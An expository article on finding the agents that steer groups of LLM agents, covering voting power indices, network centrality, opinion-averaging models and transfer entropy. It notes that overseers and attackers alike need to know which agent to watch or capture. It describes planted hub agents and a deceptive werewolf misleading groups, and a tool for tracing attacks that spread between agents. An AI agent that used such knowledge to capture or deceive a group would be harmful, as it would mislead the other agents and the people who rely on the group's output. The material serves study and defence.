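# Finding the agents that steer a group of AI agents

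## What it means for one agent to steer a group

An AI agent is a language model with a role, a memory and the ability to send messages or act. Developers often run agents in groups, where the agents' messages can affect one another. A group may be a team of three that writes and checks software, or a population of millions on a shared network. Its outcome may be an answer it returns or a convention it settles on. A few of the agents can account for most of an outcome, and they are not always the ones a reader of the transcript would pick out. Methods for finding them come from network analysis, voting theory, and experiments that change or remove an agent and run the group again. These methods measure different things, so it helps to set out what "steering" could mean before asking which agent does it.

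### Common arrangements

An agent's ability to steer a group depends heavily on which agents can see which others' messages. The group's exposure network records this. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes three common shapes for this network. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next, with no coordinator and no way to send work back. A coding task, for example, goes from design to code to review to test. In a star, specialist agents communicate only through an orchestrator, which assigns their work and assembles their results. In a mesh, each agent's instructions list the others, and it may hand work to any of them.

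*Topology Matters* (2025) defines such shapes by their links. Its version of the mesh is the complete, or fully connected, network, in which every agent has a link to every other. By those definitions, ten agents have 18 one-way links in a chain, 18 in a star and 90 in a complete network. Unlike the chain's links, all of the star's links go to or from one agent. The chain in *Topology Matters* runs in both directions, which matters a good deal for steering. In a one-way chain, the first agent's output can affect everything after it, but the last agent's output reaches no other member, even though that agent produces the final result.

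An open social network has no fixed structure. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a social network with no human members, where many kinds of agents interact. The outcome there is whatever view or habit spreads.

Researchers classify the shapes differently. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) cites a division into layered, centralised and decentralised structures plus a shared message pool, whereas *ST-EVO* (2026) treats chains, trees and stars as special cases of a general graph. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), production systems typically combine two or three forms.

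The exposure network does not specify how the group turns messages into a decision. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares voting and consensus with a third protocol in which a single judge decides. Under a judge, the other agents have no formal power and can influence the decision only through what the judge reads.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

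A hypothetical team of four agents decides whether to release software updates. A coordinator relays every message unaltered among three reviewers: a tester, a security reviewer and a documentation agent. Only the reviewers vote, with one vote each, and two votes are enough to decide.

The documentation agent sends more messages than all the other reviewers combined, nearly all of them about wording. It is the most *active* agent, since activity is only a count of messages, words or actions, but its messages almost never change another reviewer's vote.

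The coordinator is the most *central* agent. Centrality is a score for an agent's position in a network, such as its number of links, and the coordinator has three links while each reviewer has one. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews measures of power for ownership, trade and political networks, and notes that centrality measures depend only on the network's shape. The coordinator would therefore score highest before anyone had sent a message. But as long as it forwards messages faithfully, replacing it with another faithful relay would not change the votes.

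The security reviewer writes little, but when it objects, the tester nearly always changes its vote to match, and those two votes decide the outcome. The reviewer is the most *influential* agent, meaning that it has the largest share, averaged over cases, in determining the group's outcomes.

An agent is *pivotal* in a given case if a change in its behaviour would have changed the outcome. Suppose an update corrects a spelling mistake, and all three reviewers vote for it without discussing it first. No single vote is pivotal, including the security reviewer's. On the next update, the security reviewer votes against and the documentation agent votes for. The tester, unusually, keeps to its own vote in favour, and the release goes ahead by 2–1. The tester and the documentation agent are both pivotal here, although the documentation agent's vote usually makes no difference because the other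 two reviewers agree. The security reviewer is not pivotal, because if it had voted in favour, the result would have been 3–0 and the release would still have gone ahead.

An experiment by Minegishi and colleagues shows the same split between average influence and influence in a single run. They had agents repeatedly pass meaningless five-letter labels to one another until the whole population used one label. To measure average influence, they mixed three models, started each model's agents with a label specific to that model, and counted how often each label won over many trials. When every agent runs on the same model and starts with an empty memory, the winning label varies by chance from run to run. Some early messages presumably tip each run, so an agent can be pivotal in one run even if no agent or label tends to win across runs.

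Whether an agent is pivotal depends on which change we consider. Suppose the security reviewer sends the other two reviewers an objection to a third update, both switch to voting against it, and it fails 0–3. If we changed any one vote and held the other two fixed, the update would still fail, so by that test no agent was pivotal. But if we removed the objection and let the other reviewers respond to its absence, the update would go out. Voting theory uses the first kind of change, but for groups of agents that talk before they vote, we need to consider the second kind too.

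Even for plain votes, the test gives odd results when the margin is wide. *Responsibility and blame* discusses an election that one candidate wins 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, so by simple counterfactual reasoning no voter caused it. If the vote is 6–5, every voter on the winning side is critical, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes. A detector that looks only for pivotal agents will therefore find none after a landslide and just over half the group after a one-vote win.

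### Voting power

A voter may be pivotal in one case and not in another, so voting theory averages over cases. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, measured a voter's power as the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which that voter could change the outcome by changing its vote. He treated all combinations as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin.

*Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) uses a famous example in which three voters hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a measure needs 51 to pass. Three coalitions can win. In the coalitions of 50 and 49 and of 50 and 1, both members are critical, because losing either brings the total below 51. When all three vote together, only the voter with 50 is critical, because 51 votes remain without the 49 and 99 remain without the 1. The voter with 50 is therefore critical three times and the others once each. That makes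 five times in total, so the Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

The voter with 49 votes has as much power as the voter with one, because the largest voter needs a partner and either will do. The two smaller voters together have only 50 votes, which is too few to win. Weights affect power only by determining which coalitions can win. An exercise in Moravian University's *Calculating Power* has weights of 6, 3 and 2 with a quota of 8. The same coalitions win, so the shares of power are again 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If a developer weights agents' votes by, for instance, their past accuracy, an agent's power can likewise differ from its weight.

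Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different count in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). For each possible order of the voters, their method adds the votes one voter at a time and records the pivotal voter, the one whose votes bring the total to the quota.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 50, 99, 100 | 49 |
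| 50, 1, 49 | 50, 51, 100 | 1 |
| 49, 50, 1 | 49, 99, 100 | 50 |
| 49, 1, 50 | 49, 50, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 50, 49 | 1, 51, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 49, 50 | 1, 50, 100 | 50 |

The Shapley–Shubik shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. This index is the voting case of the Shapley value, which is an agent's average marginal contribution over all orders in which agents could join the group. Like Banzhaf's index, it gives the two smaller voters equal shares, but it gives the largest voter somewhat more. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* calls the two indices comparable but not equivalent, and reports striking differences between them as the number of small voters grows.

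Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that the two indices rest on different ideas. Banzhaf's measure, which Lionel Penrose had already published in 1946, concerns influence over whether a proposal passes, while Shapley and Shubik's concerns a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. The Shapley–Shubik index can therefore express only relative power. In a committee of three equal members, it gives each member 1/3 under both majority and unanimity rule, even though a member's chance of being critical is 1/2 under majority and 1/4 under unanimity. That chance is the more useful number for measuring how easily one agent can change an outcome, because a share only compares the agent with the other members.

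Both calculations describe the rules, and the actual votes may not resemble coin tosses. *Groups Can Make a Difference* (Beisbart, 2008) discusses a majority vote among five voters in which exactly two or exactly three votes in favour never occur. Every voter's chance of being critical is then zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them has any influence. Beisbart proposes measuring how often a voter could change the outcome jointly with one or more others. In ten of the twelve vote patterns that remain possible, some pair of voters could change the outcome together.

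There is good reason to worry about such dependence among language models. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), agents running on different models voted on one another's answers. Letting them see earlier votes raised the rate at which they selected the first-voted answer from 54.1% to 67.8%. Each vote had the same formal power as before, but early votes could now also influence later ones. When all the agents run on one model, their votes may be even less like independent coin tosses. Felsenthal and Machover object to one derivation of the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence because it assumes, in effect, that voters act like identical clones. This assumption is odd for a parliament, but possibly less so for copies of a single model.

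### Influence weight

Many groups settle on a number or a shade of opinion without voting. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) describes a standard model of this process, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the previous round's opinions, possibly including its own. If $M_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ puts on agent $j$, and $x(t)$ is the list of opinions at round $t$, then $x(t+1) = Mx(t)$. The opinions converge on one value if every agent's opinion can reach every other agent along some path and the network has no periodic structure that would keep opinions cycling.

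The final value is a weighted average of the starting opinions. An agent's *influence weight* is the weight of its starting opinion in that average, and the influence weights sum to one. They satisfy $c_i = \sum_j c_j M_{ji}$, where $c_i$ is agent $i$'s influence weight and $M_{ji}$ is how much agent $j$ takes account of agent $i$.

Suppose the release team estimates the risk of a failure instead of voting, and the coordinator now forms an estimate too. Each round, the coordinator puts a weight of 0.6 on the security reviewer's estimate and 0.2 each on the tester's and the documentation agent's. The security reviewer averages its own estimate equally with the coordinator's, and the tester and the documentation agent copy the coordinator. Solving the equation gives influence weights of 6/13 for the security reviewer, 5/13 for the coordinator and 1/13 for each of the others. If the security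 reviewer starts at 52% and everyone else at zero, the group ends at 24%. If the documentation agent starts at 52% and everyone else at zero, the group ends at 4%.

The security reviewer has the largest influence weight, even though only one other agent takes account of it, while three others take account of the coordinator. Golub points out that an agent can be highly central in this sense with few connections, because a single link from a highly central agent can be enough. The squares of the influence weights can also be used to calculate the effective number of agents, which measures how concentrated influence is.

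A language model that reads a transcript may not do anything similar to averaging with fixed weights. The influence weights of a real group are therefore reliable only to the extent that the averaging model fits that group.

### Two questions for a detector

Someone looking for the agents that steer a group may be asking which agents caused this outcome, or which could cause the next one. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) addresses the first question by using the record of one completed run to score each agent's role in producing the output. Answering the second question also requires judging which cases are likely to come up and what an agent might do differently in them.

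Banzhaf made a similar distinction for elections. His measure captures the power that the rules give a voter, averaged over many possible votes. He warned that it does not reflect a voter's actual ability to affect a particular election. His example was a Republican in a solidly Democratic state, who has power under the rules but lacks that ability.

In the release team, the coordinator has not meaningfully caused any of the outcomes so far, but it could cause the next one by withholding a security objection. Jiang and colleagues also found that the two questions can have different answers. In some workflows, an agent contributed little to the content of the result but would still have done great damage if it had failed.

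Someone repairing a system after a bad outcome needs to know which agent steered the group towards it. Monitoring depends mostly on knowing which agents could steer the group, since a human overseer who can read only some of the messages has to choose whose to read before anything goes wrong. An attacker needs the same knowledge to choose which agent to take over. A designer who wants a robust group has to know whether the failure or capture of any single agent would be enough to change what the group does.

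## Ranking agents by their position in the network

A developer usually knows which agents can read one another's messages before any are sent. Centrality measures use this exposure network to rank the agents, which is the easiest way to guess which ones could steer the group. *Centrality Measures in Networks* (Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi, 2016) shows that the standard measures all add up weighted counts and differ only in what they count. Choosing what to count means making an assumption about how influence travels.

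### Five measures

In the formulas here, $g_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $j$ can read agent $i$'s messages and 0 if it cannot.

*Degree centrality* is an agent's number of links. For influence, the relevant links are those to its readers, so the score is $d_i = \sum_j g_{ij}$. It ignores any influence the agent has when its readers pass its messages on.

An agent's betweenness centrality is the fraction of the shortest routes between two other agents that pass through it, averaged over all such pairs. It is useful for finding agents that could block or alter messages, provided that messages take the shortest route. *A measure of betweenness centrality* points out that in most networks information also takes longer routes.

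*Eigenvector centrality* makes an agent's score proportional to the sum of its readers' scores: $\lambda c_i = \sum_j g_{ij} c_j$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $g$. As with influence weights, one widely read reader can count for more than several that few agents read. The measure includes influence that travels along routes of any length, even routes that pass through the same agent repeatedly.

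*Katz–Bonacich centrality* counts the same routes but gives longer ones less weight. Agent $i$'s score is $c_i = \sum_{\ell} \delta^{\ell} \sum_j (g^{\ell})_{ij}$, where $(g^{\ell})_{ij}$ is the number of routes of $\ell$ steps from $i$ to $j$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a two-step route counts a tenth as much as a one-step route.

*PageRank*, which Google developed to rank web pages, divides each reader's credit among its sources. If agent $j$ reads $k_j$ others, then agent $i$'s score is $r_i = \frac{1-\zeta}{n} + \zeta \sum_j r_j \frac{g_{ij}}{k_j}$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $\zeta$ is a number below one. An agent gains more from a reader with two sources than from the same reader with a hundred.

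These measures can rank agents very differently even in a small network. For example, a network might have two teams of four, with everyone reading everyone else on the same team. A relay connects the teams by exchanging messages with one contact in each.

| Agent | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector (contact = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 4 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Other team member | 3 | 0 | 0.85 |
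| Relay | 2 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The relay ranks first on betweenness and last on the other two measures. Betweenness better identifies which agent could distort what one team learns from the other. The relay's low eigenvector score is probably more informative for predicting whose opinion will spread through repeated discussion.

*Centrality and network flow* sorts network traffic by the routes it can take and how it spreads, and matches centrality measures to the different kinds. Groups of language models produce more than one kind. An agent that posts a finding keeps a copy, and others may repeat it along many routes at once, whereas an agent that hands over a task no longer has it. A single centrality score is therefore unlikely to suit both findings and tasks.

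Researchers also have to decide what counts as a link. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) links two agents when one mentions the other or nominates it to speak next. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) uses comments on Moltbook. The agent with the highest PageRank had received comments from 423 different agents and had commented on the posts of 401. The runner-up had received comments from 288 and commented on the posts of only 12. PageRank had a correlation of 0.798 with the number of incoming links, so the two measures gave broadly similar rankings. Both are calculated from the same comments, and neither measures whether any agent changed its behaviour, so the paper goes too far in concluding that popularity drives influence on the site.

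In *Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker for Agentic AI Workflows* (2025), ranking agents by position also worked less well overall than ranking them by altering their outputs, although eigenvector centrality did better on some metrics in sequential workflows.

### Influence weights from repeated averaging

Centrality measures are less likely to rank agents differently in a star network. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* notes that degree and betweenness both reach their maximum at the centre of a star. But the DeGroot model shows why, even in a star, the links alone don't determine how much influence the hub has.

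Its averaging rule is $x(t+1) = Mx(t)$, where $M$ can be called the group's listening matrix. If the opinions converge, they end at $c\,x(0)$, where $c$ is the row of influence weights. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, find $c$ with a short argument. Let the agents talk for one round, and treat the resulting opinions, $Mx(0)$, as a new starting point. The discussion still ends in the same place, so $c\,x(0) = c\,Mx(0)$. This holds for every possible set of starting opinions, which requires

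$$c = cM.$$

The vector $c$ is the left eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries sum to one. For a single agent $i$, this means $c_i = \sum_j c_j M_{ji}$, which is the equation that gave the release team's weights.

In a star network with hub A and leaves B and C, suppose each leaf puts 0.5 on A and 0.5 on itself, while A puts 0.8 on itself and 0.1 on each leaf. For B, the equation gives $c_B = 0.1c_A + 0.5c_B$, so $c_B = 0.2c_A$. Likewise, $c_C = 0.2c_A$. The three influence weights sum to one, so $1.4c_A = 1$, which gives 0.714 for A and 0.143 for each leaf.

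If A instead puts only 0.2 on itself and 0.4 on each leaf, then $c_B = 0.8c_A$, and the weights become 0.385 for A and 0.308 for each leaf. If A starts out certain that a release is safe and both leaves start at zero, the group ends at 71% in the first case and 38% in the second. Degree and betweenness are the same in both cases because the links are the same.

In general, if A puts a weight of $w$ on each leaf, its influence is $1/(1+4w)$. This ranges from one third, when A puts no weight on its own opinion, to one, when it ignores the leaves. A hub therefore gains influence by putting less weight on the leaves' opinions, and a diagram of who can read whom does not show these weights.

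If every link runs both ways and every agent divides its attention equally among its neighbours, influence is exactly proportional to degree: $c_i = d_i/\sum_j d_j$. Under these conditions, each contact in the two-team example would have twice the relay's influence.

Golub and Jackson use influence weights to ask when a large group reaches the truth. In their model, each agent starts with an independent, unbiased but noisy estimate of some quantity. As the group grows, its final opinion converges on the true value if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. This is because an agent that keeps a fixed share of the influence passes that share of its error into the final opinion, however many other agents there are.

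A star fails this test. In a star of ten agents, where each divides its attention equally among itself and its neighbours, the hub's weight is 10/28, or about 0.36. As more leaves join, that weight falls only towards one third. A group of bounded size also keeps the crowd from becoming wise if it always gets at least some fixed share of everyone else's attention, directly or through intermediaries. How quickly the agents agree is unrelated to how accurate their agreement is.

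Copies of one model are unlikely to have independent errors, and no set of influence weights will average away a mistake that they share.

### Whether language models average

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested the DeGroot forecast directly in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. They ran groups of 20 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash for 80 rounds, mostly on random networks, with topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. They prompted some agents to give their own opinion 80% of the weight and others to give theirs 60%, with the rest split equally among their neighbours. A separate model scored how strongly each message supported or opposed the topic.

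The agents usually came to agree, and their disagreement halved about as quickly as the listening matrix predicted. But the weighted average of their starting opinions correctly predicted the final category (for, neutral or against) only 32% of the time; guessing would give 33%. Groups that started in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while discussions of veganism drifted towards favouring it. The model's own leanings seem to have mattered far more than any agent's starting position.

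Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, examined single exchanges to find which part of the averaging model fails. The study covered eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and 73,080 exchanges. It measured how far an agent's probability moved toward a peer's after the agent read the peer's message, as a fraction of the initial gap between them. Averaging requires this fraction to be between zero and one. It was sometimes negative, meaning that the agent moved away from its peer, which no listening matrix with non-negative weights can reproduce. The fraction also depended on how the message was worded.

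Dhayalkar then used the measured updates to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the population became confident in false claims regardless of the network, and algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well connected a whole network is, explained almost none of the variation in outcomes. The paper's title overstates this result. Even in the DeGroot model, connectivity determines how fast a group agrees, while the influence weights determine what it agrees on. An individual agent's position could therefore still matter even if connectivity doesn't predict the outcome.

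Both studies are nevertheless evidence against ranking agents by influence weight when the model already leans one way. If every starting position leads to much the same conclusion, starting opinions have little influence to measure. An agent that never updates is different because it repeats its position every round. Dhayalkar lists the share of such stubborn agents among the factors that replace connectivity as predictors.

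### From exposure to realised influence

A language model may also give little weight to much of what it receives, so *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent could read from what affects it. The paper's model still uses averaging but calculates the weights in stages.

The ranking starts with an exposure matrix, $\bar{W}$. Every message that agent $i$ has received from agent $j$ adds to the entry $\bar{W}_{ij}$, and old or low-quality messages can count for less. Dividing each row by its total turns $\bar{W}_{ij}$ into the share of everything agent $i$ has received that came from agent $j$.

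The next stage calculates each agent's *social power*, $\pi_j$, a form of Katz–Bonacich centrality. It uses the PageRank formula with exposure shares in place of equal shares. If $\zeta$ is zero, all agents have equal power. With a higher $\zeta$, an agent gains power when powerful agents are exposed to it.

Multiplying exposure by power gives each source a score for each reader, $s_{ij} = \bar{W}_{ij}\pi_j$. An *attention width*, $\beta$, then determines how sharply the reader concentrates on its highest-scoring sources:

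$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}.$$

Suppose a reader has three sources with scores in the ratio 3:1:1. At $\beta = 1$, the top source gets 60% of the weight. At $\beta = 0.5$, it gets 82%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it gets more than 99.9%. At $\beta = 10$, the weights are nearly equal, and the top source gets 36%.

The resulting realised-influence matrix, $C$, replaces the listening matrix. Opinions then follow the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each agent averages its neighbours' opinions but also gives some weight to its own initial opinion. The DeGroot model is the special case where that weight is zero.

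Liu and colleagues prove one result for narrow attention and one for wide attention. Both concern the effective number of agents, which is one divided by the sum of squared influence weights. The result for narrow attention applies when one agent, the hub, is the top-scoring source for every other agent and has a top-scoring source of its own. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the influence shifts to these two agents, and the effective number tends to 2. For any sufficiently small $\beta$, it is at most 8, even in a group of thousands.

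With very wide attention, scores stop mattering and each agent weighs all its sources equally. If every link runs both ways, influence is again proportional to degree, and the effective number tends to

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}.$$

This equals the size of the group only if every agent has the same number of links. In a ten-agent star, the hub has nine links and each leaf has one. The degrees sum to 18 and their squares to 90, so the effective number is $324/90 = 3.6$. Even with the widest possible attention, the star pools information about as well as three or four equally weighted agents. (This assumes that no agent counts itself as a source. If all of them do, the figure is about 5.8.)

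### Tests of the realised-influence model

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One experiment used HiddenBench, a set of reasoning problems in which each agent holds a different clue and the group can find the answer only by pooling the clues. Liu and colleagues planted an agent at the hub, fixed its answer to a wrong option, and stopped it from reading what the other agents wrote. They ran five sets of twelve problems, with five rounds of discussion for each.

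Groups of 24 agents were right 5% of the time under narrow attention ($\beta = 0.1$) and 77% under wide attention ($\beta = 10$). Groups of eight were right 8% and 73% of the time. When the hub in the smaller groups behaved normally, accuracy under narrow attention rose to 58%, so the planted answer caused most of that failure. A rule that equalises attention across sources also recovered much of the lost accuracy.

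Werewolf is a deduction game in which one agent is secretly the werewolf and each villager holds a truthful alibi clue. The werewolf sat at the hub of the network and made a false accusation. In groups of six, over five runs of 20 games, the villagers never identified the werewolf under narrow attention but did so in 87% of games under wide attention. In groups of 16, they identified it in 0% of games under narrow attention and 59% under wide attention. Without the false accusation, villagers in groups of 16 still identified the werewolf in only 16% of games under narrow attention. The larger groups therefore failed mostly because the villagers were missing one another's clues.

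AgentsNet tested where to put capable agents in a network. Each agent had to choose a colour different from its neighbours' colours. Two agents ran on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rest on a 1.5-billion-parameter version, across 30 graphs and five repetitions. Groups of 16 averaged 9.3 conflicts when the stronger agents were in the best-connected positions and 15.1 when they were at the edge. The advantage of the best-connected positions grew from 1.5 fewer conflicts in groups of eight to 10.6 fewer in groups of 50.

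Social power contributed little to the gap, which barely changed when $\zeta$ was set to zero. Degree alone was enough to identify the good positions. On networks without strong hubs, the advantage shrank to 2.2 conflicts with 16 agents and reversed with 32, although the researchers did not record enough detail to rule out chance as the cause of the reversal. In a separate test on coding teams with independently scored subtasks, placing the stronger agent at the hub helped in some repetitions and hurt in others.

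The weighted average did better here than in the experiments by Yazici and colleagues. When Qwen agents estimated a number from noisy private signals, the model's influence weights accounted for 74% of the variation in the group's estimate, compared with 28% for a plain average of the signals. A likely reason is that a language model has no prior leaning about an arbitrary number but may have one about Bitcoin.

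The benefit of wide attention also depends on how well the model uses what it reads. When Liu and colleagues repeated HiddenBench with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the planted hub rose only from 2% to 27% as attention widened. Without the planted answer, it fell from 55% to 33%. More capable models may make better use of long discussions, but none of these experiments used a model larger than 14 billion parameters.

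A more basic limitation is that the researchers imposed the attention rule themselves. Software calculated each agent's row of $C$, then added the other agents' messages to that agent's prompt, from the highest weight to the lowest, until they covered 90% of the weight. It withheld the rest. In one HiddenBench problem about evacuating from a chemical spill, an agent under narrow attention received only the hub's message and chose a lodge that nobody could reach. Under wide attention, it also received the message that the road to the lodge had washed out, and it chose correctly.

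The experiments therefore show what happens when agents can read only their most central sources, but not whether a model with every message in its prompt would favour the same sources. Testing this requires evidence of how agents' statements change after they read one another.

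## Inferring influence from records of what agents said

A discussion log shows how each agent's stated view changed after it read the others' messages. Researchers can fit a model of influence to those changes without running the group again, so using logs takes less compute than any other way of estimating realised influence.

### Fitting the Friedkin–Johnsen model

The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds stubbornness to repeated averaging. Agent $i$'s next opinion is

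$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-s_i)\,x_i(0).$$

As before, $x_j(t)$ is agent $j$'s opinion at round $t$, and $M_{ij}$ is the listening weight that agent $i$ puts on agent $j$. Each agent's listening weights sum to one. The new parameter, $s_i$, is agent $i$'s susceptibility. At $s_i = 1$ the agent averages as in the DeGroot model, and at $s_i = 0$ it keeps its first opinion, so $1-s_i$ measures its stubbornness.

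Suppose the tester in the release team has a susceptibility of 0.8. It puts listening weights of 0.5 on itself, 0.4 on the security reviewer and 0.1 on the documentation agent. Its first estimate of the risk of failure was 10%, and the three agents' current estimates are 20%, 60% and 10%. The weighted average is $0.5(20) + 0.4(60) + 0.1(10) = 35\%$, so the tester's next estimate is $0.8(35) + 0.2(10) = 30\%$.

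An analyst who has only the log can run this calculation backwards to estimate the stubbornness and listening weights. Multiplied out, the formula gives the tester's next estimate as 0.40 times its own current estimate, plus 0.32 times the security reviewer's, 0.08 times the documentation agent's and 0.20 times its own first estimate. The analyst looks for the four non-negative coefficients, summing to one, that minimise the total squared prediction error over all rounds. The coefficient on the first estimate is the stubbornness, 0.20, and dividing the other three by 0.8 gives the listening weights. This method needs several rounds in which the agents still disagree, because once they all hold the same opinion, every set of listening weights predicts the next round equally well.

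The fitted values also give each agent's influence weight, which is the share of its starting opinion in the group's average final opinion. If every agent is somewhat stubborn, or listens directly or indirectly to one that is, opinions settle at $(I-SM)^{-1}(I-S)\,x(0)$, where $S$ has the susceptibilities on its diagonal. An agent's weight, including an attacker's, is the average of its column in the matrix multiplying $x(0)$.

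He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, fitted the model to a 20-round discussion among five agents, each running on a different language model. The agents discussed a fictional person called Noah, about whom the language models should have had no prior opinion, and a sentiment classifier turned each message into a number. The fitted values imply that the starting opinion of one agent, Mistral Large, would eventually have more than 99% of the influence. Three of the other agents were estimated to be fully susceptible and the fourth almost so, so their starting opinions would have little or no lasting influence. Mistral Large's susceptibility was 0.86, so its starting opinion re-entered the discussion every round.

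In a second version, the prompts did not keep the agents' first opinions, and He and colleagues fitted the DeGroot model instead. This gave Mistral Large an influence weight of only 36%, just ahead of Qwen2.5 at 32%. Both fits rank Mistral Large first, but only the earlier one implies that it controls the group. This difference results from a small amount of estimated stubbornness. The researchers also warn that the estimates depend on which stance each agent started with.

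*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) applied a stricter test by fitting the Friedkin–Johnsen model to the early rounds of a discussion and predicting the later ones. The predictions captured much of the later movement in opinions, although the way agents updated shifted somewhat over time. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that agents from some LLM families moved outside the range of the starting opinions, which the Friedkin–Johnsen model does not allow. This happened because the agents' real anchor differed from the opinion they first stated.

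### Fitting many groups at once

A single discussion gives little data for estimating so many weights. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, instead pooled data from more than 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents and eight rounds of messages. The agents either answered maths questions with two options or said whether they agreed with political statements. Each agent had its own persona, and its prompt grouped incoming messages by whether they came from friendly or unfriendly neighbours.

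The fitted rule comes from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. It gives the probability that agent $i$ will choose option $+1$ rather than $-1$ in the next round:

$$P\big(s_i(t+1)=+1\big) = \sigma\Big(a\sum_{\text{friendly}} s_j(t) + b\sum_{\text{unfriendly}} s_j(t) + g_i\Big).$$

In this formula, $s_j(t)$ is neighbour $j$'s current choice, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly friendly and unfriendly neighbours influence the agent. The last term, $g_i$, is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers estimated from its persona and the question.

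Accuracy was scored so that always repeating an agent's last answer would earn 50%. On new questions, the rule predicted the next round with 75–86% accuracy, depending on the model and the type of question. From the first opinions alone, it predicted the later rounds with 61–77% accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini on three kinds of network not used for fitting, accuracy was 85–98% for the next round and 60–89% from first opinions alone. In groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rule predicted the next round with about 80% accuracy. Exact outcomes were harder to predict, since repeated runs with the same agents, network and question often ended differently.

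Friendly neighbours pulled much harder than unfriendly ones pushed. On the maths questions, the sum of the fitted coefficients implies that a friendly neighbour currently holding the correct answer pulled 11–17% harder than one holding an incorrect answer, depending on the model. Some of this gap may not be influence. An agent that solves the problem on its second attempt also moves towards its correct neighbours, whatever they wrote, and $g_i$ cannot capture that because it stays the same in every round.

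The rule cannot rank individual agents either, because all agents on a given model share the same $a$ and $b$, and an agent gains or loses the extra influence of being correct whenever it changes its answer.

Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, used a regression closer to the Friedkin–Johnsen model to compare language models with people. Their main task was a logic puzzle in which participants choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. For each card, the regression is

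$$c_i(t) = \alpha_1 c_i(t-1) + \alpha_2\,\bar{c}_{-i}(t-1) + \gamma\,c_i(0) + \tau p_t + \varepsilon.$$

Here $c_i(t)$ is 1 if agent $i$ selects the card and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{c}_{-i}$ is the average selection among its peers. The coefficient $\alpha_1$ measures how strongly the agent sticks to its last answer, $\alpha_2$ how strongly it follows its peers, and $\gamma$ how strongly it holds to the answer it gave before the discussion. The term $\tau p_t$ accounts for progress through the discussion, and $\varepsilon$ is the error.

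Language models in groups of three followed their peers more closely than people did in 500 discussions. Both the models and the people held on to their private first answers to some extent. The regression fitted people less well, so part of the difference may reflect human behavior that it leaves out. The regression also averages the peers together, so it shows how readily an agent follows others but not which ones.

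### Transfer entropy and counterfactual influence

The models so far assume a particular formula for how opinions change. Transfer entropy makes no such assumption. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ as

$$T_{Y\to X} = I(X_{t+1};\, Y_{\text{past}} \mid X_{\text{past}}).$$

Transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is how much knowing $Y$'s past reduces uncertainty about $X$'s next step, beyond what $X$'s own past already does. Suppose agent A votes yes or no at random each round, and agent B copies A's previous vote. The transfer entropy from A to B is one bit, and from B to A it is zero. For Gaussian signals that depend linearly on their past, transfer entropy is equivalent to Granger causality, a standard regression test, as *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) notes.

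However, if A always votes yes, the transfer entropy from A to B is zero even if B copies every vote, because A's past votes add no information about B's next vote. The measure can therefore miss a completely stubborn agent, which is one of the most important kinds to detect.

Free text is harder to handle than votes because the same message rarely occurs twice. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses language models to estimate a semantic version of transfer entropy, and found that influence differed by direction in exchanges involving persuasion and argument. *CASPIAN* (2026) applies a related measure to groups of language-model agents to trace attacks that spread between them. It calculates a separate score for each combination of sender, receiver and channel (messages, shared memory or tools), so it can detect an agent that affects others by writing a file they later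 read. *CASPIAN* calls the result "causal influence" but defines it as predictive dependence, which is all that transfer entropy can establish.

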